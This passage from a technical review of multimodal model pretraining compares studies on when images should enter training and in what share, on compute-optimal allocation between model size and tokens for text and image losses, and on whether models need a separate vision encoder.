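Comparing the first two runs would measure the effect of the added words, and comparing the padded run with the image run would measure the effect of the images. The last run would show how much language ability the developer could have gained with the same compute. Each model would need tests on unfamiliar text, code and mathematics, before and after fine-tuning.

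Running the set at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs would take about a tenth of the compute of DeepSeek's run. If the gaps shrank steadily with scale, a developer could reasonably extrapolate across the remaining factor of 40 in compute. Otherwise, the only sure test would be to train a flagship model twice, once with images and once without.

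## When images should enter training, and in what share

With a fixed number of image tokens, a developer can spread them thinly through the whole run or concentrate them near the end. If images make up a fraction f of all training tokens and enter after a fraction s of the run, then

share after entry = f ÷ (1 − s)

If images supply 10% of all training tokens, they make up 10% of the tokens throughout the run when they enter at the start. When they enter later, they make up a larger share of the remaining tokens: 20% if they enter halfway through and 50% if they enter after 80% of the run. The total number of tokens is the same in each case, so under C = 6ND the schedules take the same compute. They can still produce different models, and only a late start lets a developer reuse an existing language model.

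Training on text first seems sensible because text helps a model learn about images more than images help it learn about text. But a model trained on text for a long time may learn to rely on words and make poor use of images added later.

### Moonshot AI's comparison

Moonshot AI tested exactly these three schedules for Kimi K2.5 and gives the scores in *Kimi K2.5*:

| Images enter | Share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
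|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| After 50% | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Starting early gave the best score on five of the six measures, but the gaps were small. Scores for the earliest and latest starts differed by 4.8 points in visual reasoning, 4.2 in reading text, 2.4 in text knowledge and less than one in text reasoning and code. Moonshot AI does not give the size of the test models, the number of tokens, the names of the tests or the variation between repeated runs, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. Its training curves show that text scores dipped and then gradually recovered when images entered at the midpoint or later, but did not dip with an early start.

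The table cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of share, because the total number of image tokens is fixed and the two always change together. The schedule that introduced images latest may have performed worse because they arrived late or because they suddenly made up half of the data.

It is also unclear how the result relates to K2.5 itself. Moonshot AI writes that K2.5 mixes text and vision at a constant ratio throughout training. But the joint run continued from a copy of Kimi K2 saved near the end of that model's text training, and the two runs were about equally long. Images therefore entered about halfway through the backbone's total training, which is closer to the middle row of the table than to the first. Moonshot AI does not say how near the end the copy was saved, what share of the joint run was images, or whether the test models also started from a text-trained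 model. The description suggests that they started from scratch, in which case the schedule the company tested differs from the one it used for K2.5.

### Delaying images by a quarter of the run

Brown and colleagues ran a similar test and published the details. In each run, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone with 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and image-text data made up 10% of the training examples. In the runs that introduced images late, they attached a new vision encoder with random parameters to the partly trained language model and raised the learning rate of the new parts over 4,000 updates.

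| Images enter | Image-text share from then on | VQA accuracy | Charts and written text only | Text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first update | 10% | 42.5 | 32.5 | 50.8 |
| After 25% | 13% | 35.0 | 19.4 | 52.0 |
| After 50% | 20% | 35.1 | 17.0 | 51.0 |
| After 75% | 40% | 34.4 | 17.2 | 50.8 |

A model given no images scores about 28% on these VQA tests, so delaying images for the first quarter of the training run removed about half of the gain from them. Scores fell most on questions about charts and written text. The delay raised text benchmark scores by at most 1.2 points, and longer delays eliminated that gain.

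Delaying images by up to a quarter of the run lowered scores sharply, but longer delays lowered them very little more. This suggests that the late runs share some handicap other than the language model slowly becoming less receptive to images, which should have kept lowering the scores. One candidate is the encoder, which in these runs has to learn from scratch while attached to a backbone that can already predict text. Moonshot AI started K2.5's encoder from an existing one, and if it did the same in its tests, that could explain why its gaps were smaller.

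### Vision laziness

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* proposes a mechanism called vision laziness to explain the damage. The longer a model has trained on text alone, the less it uses its visual parameters once training includes images.

Their first experiment seems to show a large effect of timing. Each model trained on one trillion tokens, of which the first 0 to 800 billion were text only and the rest were half text and half visual data. Later starts on visual data steadily lowered scores on general visual questions, on charts and documents, and on image generation. Language scores improved with later starts but levelled off between 600 and 800 billion tokens of text. However, the model with the latest start trained on only 100 billion visual tokens, while the one that started at once trained on 500 billion. The lower visual scores could come from the delay, the smaller amount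 of visual data, or both.

A second experiment kept the amounts of data equal but trained on each kind separately. Half of the tokens were text, a quarter taught the model to describe images and a quarter taught it to generate them. The researchers tried all six possible orders and compared the results with a model trained on everything at once. No order matched the joint model on visual tasks, even those that began with vision, as a child does. Mixing 12.5% of the earlier data into each later stage helped slightly. The experiment is strong evidence against strict stages, because a model trained on one kind of data at a time forgets the others. But developers who add vision late usually keep a large share of text in the mixture, so the experiment doesn't represent their practice well.

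To look for the mechanism, the researchers took copies of a language model saved after 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800 billion text tokens. They trained each copy on another 200 billion tokens, half text and half visual, so all five saw the same amount of visual data. Each copy also received a new feed-forward network for image tokens, starting from random values. One series of models learned to describe images and another learned to generate them. The researchers then measured four quantities:

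- the size of the image network's outputs during training
- the size of the vectors for the special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends
- the size of the image network's outputs when the finished model processes a picture
- the fraction of attention that goes to image tokens

All four fell as the text-only stage grew longer. The proposed explanation is that a strong language model can predict much of a caption from the preceding words, so training does less to develop the parameters that process the picture.

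The explanation fits captions better than image generation. A model that generates a picture has to predict the image itself, which it can't do through good guesses about words, yet the measures fell in both series. The measures are also indirect, since a network with smaller outputs is not necessarily less useful. The researchers did not test whether forcing a late-trained model to use its visual parameters more would improve its scores, and they say only that laziness may explain the earlier decline.

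*Staying VIGILant* (2026) uses the similar term "visual laziness" differently, to describe a fully trained model that answers from learned language patterns even though the picture contains the relevant clues. The term applies regardless of the schedule used to train the model.

### The test on two trillion tokens

The same researchers repeated the timing comparison with larger models, which have 13.5 billion parameters and use 1.5 billion of them for each token. Each model trained on two trillion tokens. One version received visual data from the start. Another received it only after 60% of the run, at a higher density that kept the total number of visual tokens the same. A third also received it from the start but used a different mixture.

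| Visual data | Share of visual data | Text accuracy | VQA accuracy | Charts and written text only | DPG-Bench (following prompts) | Image loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 50% | 52.86 | 41.42 | 25.15 | 0.676 | 0.261 |
| After 60% of the run | 50% overall | 51.78 | 40.66 | 26.22 | 0.672 | 0.269 |
| From the start | 30% | 54.31 | 43.08 | 27.23 | 0.689 | 0.272 |

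The late start lowered text accuracy by 1.1 points and VQA accuracy by 0.8 points. On charts and written text, where Brown and colleagues saw the largest damage, the late model did about a point better. These are single runs, and a one-point gap is close to what chance can produce.

The description of the late run also has an arithmetic problem. Half of two trillion tokens is one trillion, but the last 40% of the run contains only 800 billion. Unless the researchers counted the shares in some other way, the late model must have been trained on less visual data than the early one, which would make the true effect of timing even smaller.

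### Later images lower the caption loss

Some measurements favour a later start. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models of 300 million and one billion parameters on 56 billion tokens, 45% of them captioned images, and varied when the captions entered. In the larger model, starting late enough that captions made up 78% of the remaining tokens lowered the caption loss from 0.966 to 0.903 but raised the text loss from 3.026 to 3.159. When the final stage contained only captions, the caption loss fell to 0.871 but the text loss rose to 5.854.

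They explain this with a formula that splits each loss into two parts. The base part depends on how many useful tokens the model has seen in total, in any order. A text token hardly counts towards the caption loss, where it is worth about 1.3% of a caption token. With fixed totals the base is the same for every schedule, so timing matters only through the other part, a shift caused by the current mixture. Leaving aside a factor for how long the mixed stage lasts, the shift is

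shift = B × kR ÷ (kR + 1 − R)

where R is the share of captions after they enter, B is the largest possible shift, and k measures how strongly captions pull the model away from text. The shift lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss, with different values of B and k. For text, their 300-million-parameter model has k = 0.105. At R = 0.45 the text loss rises by 8% of the maximum, and at R = 0.78 by 27%. The formula breaks down when the mixture has no text at all, where the damage is far larger than it predicts.

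The benefit of a late start for captions shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters, while the harm to text stays the same. Going from 300 million to one billion parameters should cut the benefit by 45%, and the measured gap between the earliest and latest schedules fell by 40%. If the trend continues, large models will benefit little from a late start.

The lower caption loss also did not produce better answers about images. On MME, a test of visual perception, the one-billion-parameter model scored 70.6% with an early start, 70.9% with captions at 78% of the final stage and 68.4% with captions alone. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 48.6% with the early start and 45.7% with captions at 78%. The lower loss may measure only how well a model predicts captions right after training mostly on them. Liew and colleagues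 conclude that developers should introduce images early, but they used small models trained on relatively few tokens and tested them without the fine-tuning that Brown and colleagues used.

### How large the share should be

Experiments favour a modest share of images, though they measure that share in different ways. In *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) started from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, saved 80% of the way through its training on 4.3 trillion text tokens. They trained it on 28 billion more tokens with different shares of captioned images, then fine-tuned it on questions about images. The results were best when 10% to 20% of the tokens were visual. Larger shares lowered the text scores, and a stage with images alone hurt both text and vision. A share of 1% was slightly worse for vision than no images at all, perhaps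 because the model had too few examples to learn the new task.

In a smaller model of 79 million parameters, larger shares of images worked better. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the best share falls as models grow, large models would need only a small proportion of images, which would be consistent with DeepSeek's choice of one eighth.

Keh and colleagues also trained models from scratch on mixtures of text and images, and every increase in the image share lowered both text and vision scores. They trained these models on only 28 billion tokens in total, about an eighth of what Brown and colleagues used in their delay test. A model has barely learned language by that point, so the result may not hold for longer runs, as Keh and colleagues point out.

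With eight times as much training, Brown and colleagues found a gain from images up to a share of about 30%:

| Image-text share of sequences | VQA accuracy | Text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.2 | 49.3 |
| 30% | 43.4 | 48.0 |
| 50% | 43.0 | 47.7 |

Raising the image share from 10% to 30% increased VQA accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered text scores by 1.3 points. In the delay test, introducing images at the first update instead of a quarter of the way through training raised VQA accuracy by 7.5 points with no extra compute. For a new model of this size, timing matters more than the exact share. Most of the loss on text occurs because images displace text in training. When Brown and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of text tokens, the mixed models trailed text-only models by an average of 0.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.6 points at 4 billion.

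*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also arrived at a 30% visual share, after testing mixtures at one trillion tokens each. The best mixture for visual questions was 70% text, 25% data for describing images and 5% data for generating them, with an average VQA accuracy of 38.5%. When the visual data was split evenly between describing and generating, accuracy varied little with the text share: 37.0% at 50% text, 36.6% at 60%, 38.1% at 70% and 37.0% at 80%. Differences of that size between neighbouring runs look partly random.

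These shares are not directly comparable. Brown and colleagues count whole sequences, including captions, and only about 80% of the tokens in such a sequence are image tokens, so their 30% share is about 24% of all tokens. The 30% in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* includes images that the model learns to generate. Keh and colleagues' share applies only to a short final stage, which had less than 1% as many tokens as the text training before it.

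### What "5% of the compute budget" means

The abstract of *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports strong image generation with only 5% of the compute budget. That 5% is the share of training tokens used to teach the model to generate images. The model still trained on the full two trillion tokens.

In the two-trillion-token runs, the evenly divided mixture used 500 billion tokens (25%) for image generation. The 5% mixture used 100 billion and put the other 400 billion into text. It did slightly better than the even mixture on following prompts, on text and on visual questions. Its image loss was slightly worse, and so was its Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (5.23 against 5.13, where lower is better).

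The result is still useful to a developer who wants a model that can generate images, because it shows that a small proportion of image-generation data is enough when the rest of the run teaches language and image understanding. It does not separate the effect of less image-generation data from that of 40% more text. The researchers also say that raising the proportion of image-generation data later in training, or adding a separate stage for it, still improves the pictures.

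### Reusing a finished language model

The fixed-budget tests count the compute used in each schedule's text-only stage, but a developer who already has a finished language model doesn't need to repeat that stage. The useful comparison is then between the best model the developer can make by adding images to the existing one and the best model they could train from scratch with the same additional compute.

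Training Kimi K2.5 on images from the first token would have meant discarding Kimi K2's text training. In Moonshot AI's table, adding images later lowers scores on visual tests by one to five points, and many companies would accept that loss to keep their language model.

The penalty may also shrink if the image stage is long enough. Brown and colleagues added a new encoder to a language model that had already trained on a trillion text tokens, and the result scored 48.6% on VQA. A model of the same size that trained on images from the start scored 49.0% and took 1.04 × 10²² FLOPs in total. The added stage took 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than 40% of that, and used roughly 100 billion tokens of image-text data, over four times as many as the delayed runs that did badly.

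Keh and colleagues found that adding images shortly before a language model finishes its text training worked better than waiting until the end. They added images to copies of the model saved after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the text training, using the same 28 billion tokens with a 10% image share each time. Scores on both text and images rose up to the 80% copy and then fell. Across six tasks, the 80% copy scored about two points higher on average than the finished model.

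The learning rate may explain the drop from 80% to 100% better than the amount of text does. At 80% the rate was still fairly high, and the mixed stage could finish the original schedule. At 100% the rate had fallen almost to zero, so Keh and colleagues had to raise it again, which can undo some of what the model learned. They did not test a finished model without raising the rate. The rise from 20% to 80% also does not show that adding images later is better, because the later copies had trained on up to four times as much text.

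A developer can act on this result by saving a copy of the language model before its learning rate falls. Storing the copy takes no training compute, and the developer can still finish the text model and release it. Moonshot AI similarly used a copy of K2 from near the end of training, although the company does not give its reason.

A developer who is about to train a new backbone anyway saves nothing by adding images later, and in most tests with fixed budgets, including images from the start gave better results. DeepSeek was in this position with V4.1-Flash, because the new architecture meant the company could not simply continue training the V4 weights.

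### An experiment that could decide

The results differ mainly in how much VQA accuracy models lose when images enter training late, from less than one point in the two-trillion-token runs to about eight in Brown and colleagues' delay test. The experiments also differ in total visual data, encoder and length of the image stage, any of which could account for the gap.

A decisive experiment would separately vary when images enter training, how much image data is used in total, and whether the encoder is trained beforehand or starts from random values. Four entry times (the start, 25%, 50% and 75%) and two amounts of image data would give 16 combinations. Training each from three random starting points would take 48 runs, or about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs at the compute per run that Brown and colleagues used. That is around 3% of the compute for the backbone of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Runs that add images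 late could share their text-only training, which would reduce the total.

The experiment would also need models that start from a finished language model and spend the whole 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs on the mixed stage, since a company with an existing model could take this approach. If these models answered visual questions as well as models trained on images from the start, and did better on text and code, reusing the language model would be the better method at that size. Repeating the main comparisons with a backbone ten times larger would show whether the disadvantage of adding images late shrinks, as the two-trillion-token runs weakly suggest, or whether larger language models are harder to train to understand images.

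## How to divide compute between model size and data

After settling the mixture of text and images, a developer has to decide how large the model should be. Under C = 6ND, doubling the number of parameters on a fixed compute budget halves the number of training tokens. A model that is too large is trained on too little data to make use of its parameters, while one that is too small gains little from the data it is trained on. The compute-optimal allocation is the split between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss.

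The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that when the compute budget for a text-only model grows, model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate. A model trained on both text and images has one size but more than one kind of loss, and the best size for text may not be the best for images. Three research groups have measured the best allocation for such models and reached different results.

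### The equal-budget method

Researchers look for the best allocation by giving models of different sizes the same compute, which papers call IsoFLOP analysis. It takes four steps:

1. Fix a budget C and train several model sizes, each on D = C/(6N) tokens.
2. Plot the loss against the logarithm of N. The points form a valley, so fit a parabola and read off the size at its lowest point.
3. Repeat at larger budgets.
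4. Plot the best sizes against the budgets, with both on logarithmic scales. If the points fall on a straight line, the best size grows as C^a, where a is the slope.

The best number of tokens then grows as C^b. Because size and tokens multiply to give the budget, a + b = 1.

A formula fitted to real models can stand in for the training runs in a small example. Shukor, Fini and colleagues, in their *Supplementary material*, give one for their mixture-of-experts models, where N counts active parameters:

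L = 2.158 + 381,773/N^0.710 + 4,659/D^0.372

This is the standard formula that Aghajanyan and colleagues used, E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Three sizes at each of two budgets give these losses:

| Budget (FLOPs) | Active parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.5 billion | 200 billion | 2.704 |
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion | 100 billion | 2.690 |
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 2 billion | 50 billion | 2.741 |
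| 6 × 10²¹ | 1 billion | 1,000 billion | 2.474 |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 2 billion | 500 billion | 2.460 |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 4 billion | 250 billion | 2.484 |

The parabola's minimum is at 0.82 billion parameters and 122 billion tokens for the smaller budget, and at 1.81 billion parameters and 552 billion tokens for the larger one. When the budget rises tenfold, the best model size rises 2.2-fold and the best token count rises 4.5-fold. The exponents are the base-10 logarithms of those factors, so a is 0.35 and b is 0.65.

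Calculus gives the same result directly. Minimising the standard formula under C = 6ND leads to

a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β)

which here come to 0.344 and 0.656. A large α means that the loss from limited size disappears quickly as the model grows. A small increase in size is then enough, and most of a larger budget should go to tokens.

Loss changes little near the best model size. At the smaller budget, models of 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters differ in loss by only half a percent, and any size from about 0.6 to 1.1 billion comes within 0.3% of the minimum, a difference that a new random seed alone can produce. Missing the best size slightly therefore does little harm, but the best size is also hard to measure. If chance made it appear 1.4 times too small at one budget and 1.4 times too large at a budget ten times larger, the estimate of the exponent a would be 0.29 too high.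 Studies use more than two budgets to average out such errors, but differences of a few hundredths between published exponents still mean little.

### Joint training alone changes the allocation little

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch on captioned images, illustrated documents and plain text. The models without mixture-of-experts layers had 0.3 to 4 billion parameters. They measured loss on text tokens only, averaged over held-out samples of all three kinds of data. About 54% of the tokens in their standard mixture came from images.

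For models without an encoder, the best model size grew as C^0.53 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.47, where C is training compute. Chinchilla's exponents for text alone were 0.46 and 0.54. The loss of the best models fell as C^−0.049, almost the same rate as GPT-3's C^−0.048, so doubling the compute lowers it by about 3%. The researchers conclude that these models follow much the same scaling laws as text-only models, and that model size and training tokens should grow roughly in proportion.

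They also conclude that jointly trained models should be somewhat larger than text-only models on the same budget, because their exponent for size, 0.53, is above Chinchilla's 0.46. The evidence for this is weak. Shukor and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random samples of their runs, drawn with replacement. The exponent for size averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so Chinchilla's value is within one standard deviation of the average. The exponent for tokens had a smaller standard deviation, 0.06. The runs covered many token counts but only six model sizes, so the exponent for size is harder to estimate.

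The same caution applies to models with a vision encoder, which do best with more backbone parameters per training token. According to Shukor and colleagues, the best ratio of parameters to tokens grows as C^0.076 with an encoder and as C^0.053 without one. When the compute budget rises a hundredfold, the ratio therefore rises by 42% with an encoder and by 28% without one. The published exponents for the encoder models, 0.64 for size and 0.46 for tokens, are also inconsistent, because together they would make 6ND grow faster than the compute budget. The ratio of C^0.076 implies an exponent of about 0.54 for size instead, almost the same as without an encoder.

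Changing the mixture had a larger effect. The exponent for tokens was 0.47 when captioned images made up 45% of the data and 0.49 at 40%, but it fell to 0.43 at 30% and 0.42 at 20%. Captioned images contain more image tokens than text tokens, so Shukor and colleagues suggest that when images dominate, training for longer lowers the loss faster than enlarging the model does. These differences are also within the spread of the repeated fits, but they agree with the next result, which is much stronger.

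### Images need more tokens per parameter

Tong and colleagues applied the equal-budget method to models that generate images as well as text. They analysed the two losses separately, the text loss on held-out web pages and the image loss on held-out pictures. In models without experts, the best allocation was

- for text: N ∝ C^0.47 and D ∝ C^0.53
- for images: N ∝ C^0.37 and D ∝ C^0.63

The text exponents match Chinchilla's closely. For images, tokens should grow much faster than size.

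A developer usually wants to know how much data a model of a given size needs. The budget can be removed from the two relations by solving the first for C and inserting it into the second, which gives D ∝ N^(b/a):

- for text: D ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13
- for images: D ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70

The ratio of image data needed to text data needed grows as N^(1.70 − 1.13), or N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. It grows by a factor of 100^0.57, about 14, from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and by 1,000^0.57, about 51, from 1 billion to 1 trillion.

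Suppose, as an arbitrary starting point, that a model with 1 billion parameters does best with 30 billion tokens of each kind:

| Parameters | Text tokens needed | Image tokens needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30 billion | 30 billion | 1 |
| 100 billion | 5.5 trillion | 75 trillion | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 74 trillion | 3,800 trillion | 51 |

At 100 billion parameters, the 75 trillion image tokens alone would take 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, ten times the compute of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If the developer stops once the model has seen enough text for its size, the model is undertrained on images, meaning it is too large for the image data it has seen. If the developer keeps the mixture fixed and continues until the model has seen enough images, it is overtrained on text. The text loss still falls, but a larger model trained for a shorter time would have reached a lower loss with the same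 compute. Changing the mixture doesn't easily solve the problem, because fourteen image tokens for every text token would make images 93% of the data, and shares of 10% to 30% worked best in the experiments on mixtures.

The conflict between text and images looks milder when the compute budget is fixed instead of the model size. Suppose the best model for both has 1 billion parameters at some budget. At a budget about 18,000 times larger, the best model for text has 100 billion parameters, while the best model for images has 38 billion and trains on 2.7 times as many tokens. The same exponents give a 14-fold gap in tokens when both models have 100 billion parameters, because training a model of that size on all the image data it could use takes extra compute.

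In the worked example, a model 2.7 times larger than the best size needs almost 60% more compute to reach the same loss. The figure for images should be roughly similar, since the exponents are close. That much extra compute would be expensive at frontier scale, but a developer could accept it, or choose a size between the two optima and need less extra compute in either case.

The conflict did not yet hurt performance at the budgets that Tong and colleagues tested. At 10²¹ FLOPs, their joint model scored 0.622 on DPG-Bench, compared with 0.598 for a model trained only to generate images from captions, and it did no worse on text than a text-only model. If the exponents are right, the conflict will hurt performance only as models grow.

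### How a mixture of experts changes the allocation

Tong and colleagues tested how much a model gains from extra inactive experts, which add no FLOPs. They kept 16 experts active for each token and raised the total from 32 to 1,008, so the active share fell from 50% to 1.6%. Text perplexity and image generation improved throughout. The image loss kept falling when the model used SigLIP 2's image vectors but levelled off when it used FLUX.1's codes.

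They then repeated the equal-budget analysis on models with 16 times as many experts as each token uses. The exponent for text tokens rose from 0.53 to 0.59 and the one for image tokens from 0.63 to 0.64, so the gap between them fell from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same derivation as before, the relative need for image data now grows as N^0.34. From 1 billion to 100 billion active parameters, it rises about 5-fold instead of 14-fold, and from 1 billion to 1 trillion, about 10-fold instead of 51-fold.

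Shukor and colleagues found a similar change in the models that only read images. Using eight experts, with one active for each token, raised the exponent for tokens from 0.47 to 0.66. This happened because α, the exponent for size in the fitted formula, rose from 0.30 to 0.71, while β, the exponent for data, rose only from 0.34 to 0.37. The inactive experts probably already supply much of the capacity that a model without experts gets by growing, so adding active parameters soon stops helping and more data becomes the better use of compute.

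Tong and colleagues describe the narrower gap as the mixture of experts harmonising the two kinds of data. Almost all of the change comes from text, which needs more data than before. Under their exponents, a hundredfold increase in active parameters raises the need for text 180-fold without experts and about 750-fold with them. Starting from the 30 billion tokens in the earlier example, that would be roughly 5.5 trillion text tokens without experts and 23 trillion with them. This makes it easier for a developer with plenty of text to satisfy both losses. But Tong and colleagues also argue that good text is nearly used up, and if they are right, the solution depends on the scarcer kind of data.

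### A study that favours larger models

Wu and colleagues, whose models also use a mixture of experts, found almost the opposite allocation. For text, the best model size grew as about C^0.65 and the number of tokens as C^0.35. For the words in image-text data, the exponent for size fell from 0.686 with 10 multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens to 0.622 with 30.

| Study and design | Loss | Size exponent (a) | Token exponent (b) | Growth in size for 100 times the compute | Growth in tokens |
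|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, no experts | Text | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8 | 12 |
| Shukor and colleagues, no experts | Average of text, captions and documents | 0.53 | 0.47 | 11 | 9 |
| Shukor and colleagues, with experts | The same average | 0.36 | 0.66 | 5 | 21 |
| Tong and colleagues, no experts | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 | 9 | 11 |
| Tong and colleagues, no experts | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 | 5 | 18 |
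| Tong and colleagues, with experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 | 7 | 15 |
| Tong and colleagues, with experts | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 | 5 | 19 |
| Wu and colleagues, with experts | Text | 0.65 | 0.35 | 20 | 5 |
| Wu and colleagues, with experts | Words in image-text data | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 17 to 24 | 4 to 6 |

With a hundred times the compute, a developer who followed Wu and colleagues would build a model 20 times larger and train it on five times as much text. A developer using Tong and colleagues' text exponents for models with experts would build a model seven times larger and train it on 15 times as much text.

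The conflict between text and images also nearly disappears. With 30 multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens, the relative need for multimodal data would grow only 1.4-fold as a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion active parameters. With 10 per 100, it would shrink to about 70% of its starting value. Part of the difference arises because predicting the words next to a picture is still a language task, while Tong and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the picture itself. A developer whose model only reads images may therefore not face the 14-fold increase.

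That does not explain why the exponents for plain text differ so much. The architecture is an unlikely cause, because a mixture of experts lowered the size exponent in both of the other studies and should have done so here. Differences in how the researchers collected and counted their data are more likely explanations.

Wu and colleagues trained each model size once for each mixture, on 250 billion text tokens, and took the losses for smaller budgets from partway through that run. They held the learning rate constant after the warm-up. If lowering it would have helped large and small models by different amounts, the best model size estimated from these losses could be wrong. Shukor and colleagues lowered the rate during the final part of each run.

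The limit of 250 billion tokens also removes small models from the comparison as the compute budget rises. A model with 71 million active parameters reaches the limit at about 10²⁰ FLOPs. At 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, near the top of the range used for the compensation estimate, only the three largest models, with 590 million, 874 million and 3 billion active parameters, have long enough runs. A parabola can be fitted exactly to any three points, so the fit can't show whether a parabola is the right shape. If the true minimum lies near the smallest remaining size, the estimated best size will tend to rise as small models drop out, which makes the exponent too large.

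How the papers count parameters may have an effect in the same direction. Wu and colleagues leave out the token table, as Kaplan and colleagues did, while Shukor and colleagues count all parameters. A table of 50,257 rows would add about 45% to the parameter count of Wu and colleagues' smallest model and 3% to that of their largest, so leaving it out makes the growth in model size look steeper.

As a check, Wu and colleagues also estimated the allocation from the training-curve envelope, which is the lowest loss any model reached at each compute budget during training. They recorded which model achieved each of these losses. The exponents were in a similar range to the first estimates, and those for the image-text loss moved in the same direction when the mixture changed. The envelope uses the same runs, learning rates and token limit, so it would share most of the errors described here.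 Because there are only six model sizes, the estimated best size also jumps from one to the next.

Researchers could test these results against each other without much new compute by retraining the smaller models from Wu and colleagues on up to a trillion tokens each, lowering the learning rate at the end of every token budget. This would show whether the 0.65 figure holds. Training the three smallest models, which have 539 million active parameters in total, would take 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, less than the 4.5 × 10²¹ that the largest original run used on text alone.

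### Using the exponents at frontier size

Tong and colleagues give no uncertainty for their exponents, so the 14-fold figure looks more exact than it is. If the size exponent were 0.45 for text and 0.39 for images, each 0.02 away from the published value, the factor at 100 billion parameters would be 5. With errors of 0.02 in the other direction, it would be 43. Both losses come from the same trained models, so some of the random error may cancel out when comparing them, but nobody has measured how much. The 51-fold figure for 1 trillion parameters is even less certain, because an error in an exponent has a larger effect the further a developer extrapolates.

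In one test of extrapolation, Shukor and colleagues used the formula fitted to models without experts, of at most 3.4 billion parameters, to predict the loss of a model with 8 billion. The predictions were off by 0.55% on average, slightly less than for the models used in the fit. But a formula can predict losses well and still get the best model size wrong, because loss changes little near that size. The test also covered less than a 2.5-fold increase in size, and the researchers leave open whether the laws hold for extremely large models.

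Commercial models allow a rough comparison with the mixture-of-experts formula from the worked example at larger scale. The formula gives 17 billion active parameters and 42 trillion tokens for the 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and DeepSeek used 16 billion and 45 trillion. It gives 19 billion active parameters for Kimi K2.5, counting only its text-only training, but Moonshot AI used 32 billion. With a size exponent of 0.65 and the same starting point, the best model trained with the same compute as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would have about 260 billion active parameters and 2.8 trillion training tokens.

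The close match for DeepSeek is partly luck. The size exponent has a standard deviation of 0.09 for the models without experts, and an error that large would change the prediction by a factor of 2.2 in either direction. The formula also comes from models with eight experts per layer, while DeepSeek's model has about 35 times as many total parameters as active ones.

Companies don't choose a model's size based on training loss alone, so the sizes they choose cannot confirm any of these laws. A smaller model costs less each time a customer uses it, and a developer who expects heavy use may train it well beyond the compute-optimal point. Tong and colleagues note that many recent language models are heavily overtrained in this sense. Needing more image tokens is less of a drawback for such a developer, who already plans to train on more tokens than the text loss alone would justify.

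## Does a model need a separate vision encoder?

A developer who adds a ready-made vision encoder to a model also benefits from the encoder's earlier training. For SigLIP 2, the image side of that training took about 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs. Most comparisons of models with and without an encoder leave out this compute. For example, *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared models that use SigLIP 2 with encoder-free ones at budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOPs for image-text data. The image side of SigLIP 2's training had already taken about 24 times the largest of those budgets.

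The omission matters little to a company that trains a very large model, since 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs is less than 1% of the compute in Kimi K2.5's joint training run. It matters more for research, because if a model with SigLIP 2 beats an encoder-free model, the reason could be the encoder itself or the 40 billion image-text pairs it learned from.

### Encoders in current models

Developers currently use three designs. DeepSeek used one for V4.1-Flash, training the encoder separately before attaching it to the backbone. Moonshot AI used another for Kimi K3, starting the encoder from random values and training it together with the backbone. Brown and colleagues modelled their own encoder on Kimi K3's.

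The third design has no encoder. Google used it for the 12B Unified version of Gemma 4, which groups nine patches of 16 × 16 pixels into one token covering 48 × 48 pixels. According to Chen and colleagues, a few normalisation steps and two matrices then convert the pixels into a vector of the backbone's width. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, also has no encoder. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes it as an open model with a trillion parameters that accepts images, text and audio. Inkling processes patches with a small four-layer network that combines neighbouring pixels in stages. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, uses an encoder.

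At equal lifetime compute, Brown and colleagues tested separately what an encoder's earlier training, its vision-only parameters and its position before the backbone contribute.

### Training the encoder beforehand

To test whether training the encoder first helps, Brown and colleagues gave models with a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone a total budget of 1.04 × 10²² FLOPs and varied the share used to train the encoder before joint training. They trained the encoder with four methods. MetaCLIP teaches it to match pictures with their captions. WebSSL uses only images and teaches it to fill in hidden patches and to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. Cap attaches a small text decoder that writes the caption word by word, and CapPa also trains that decoder to predict all the words at once.

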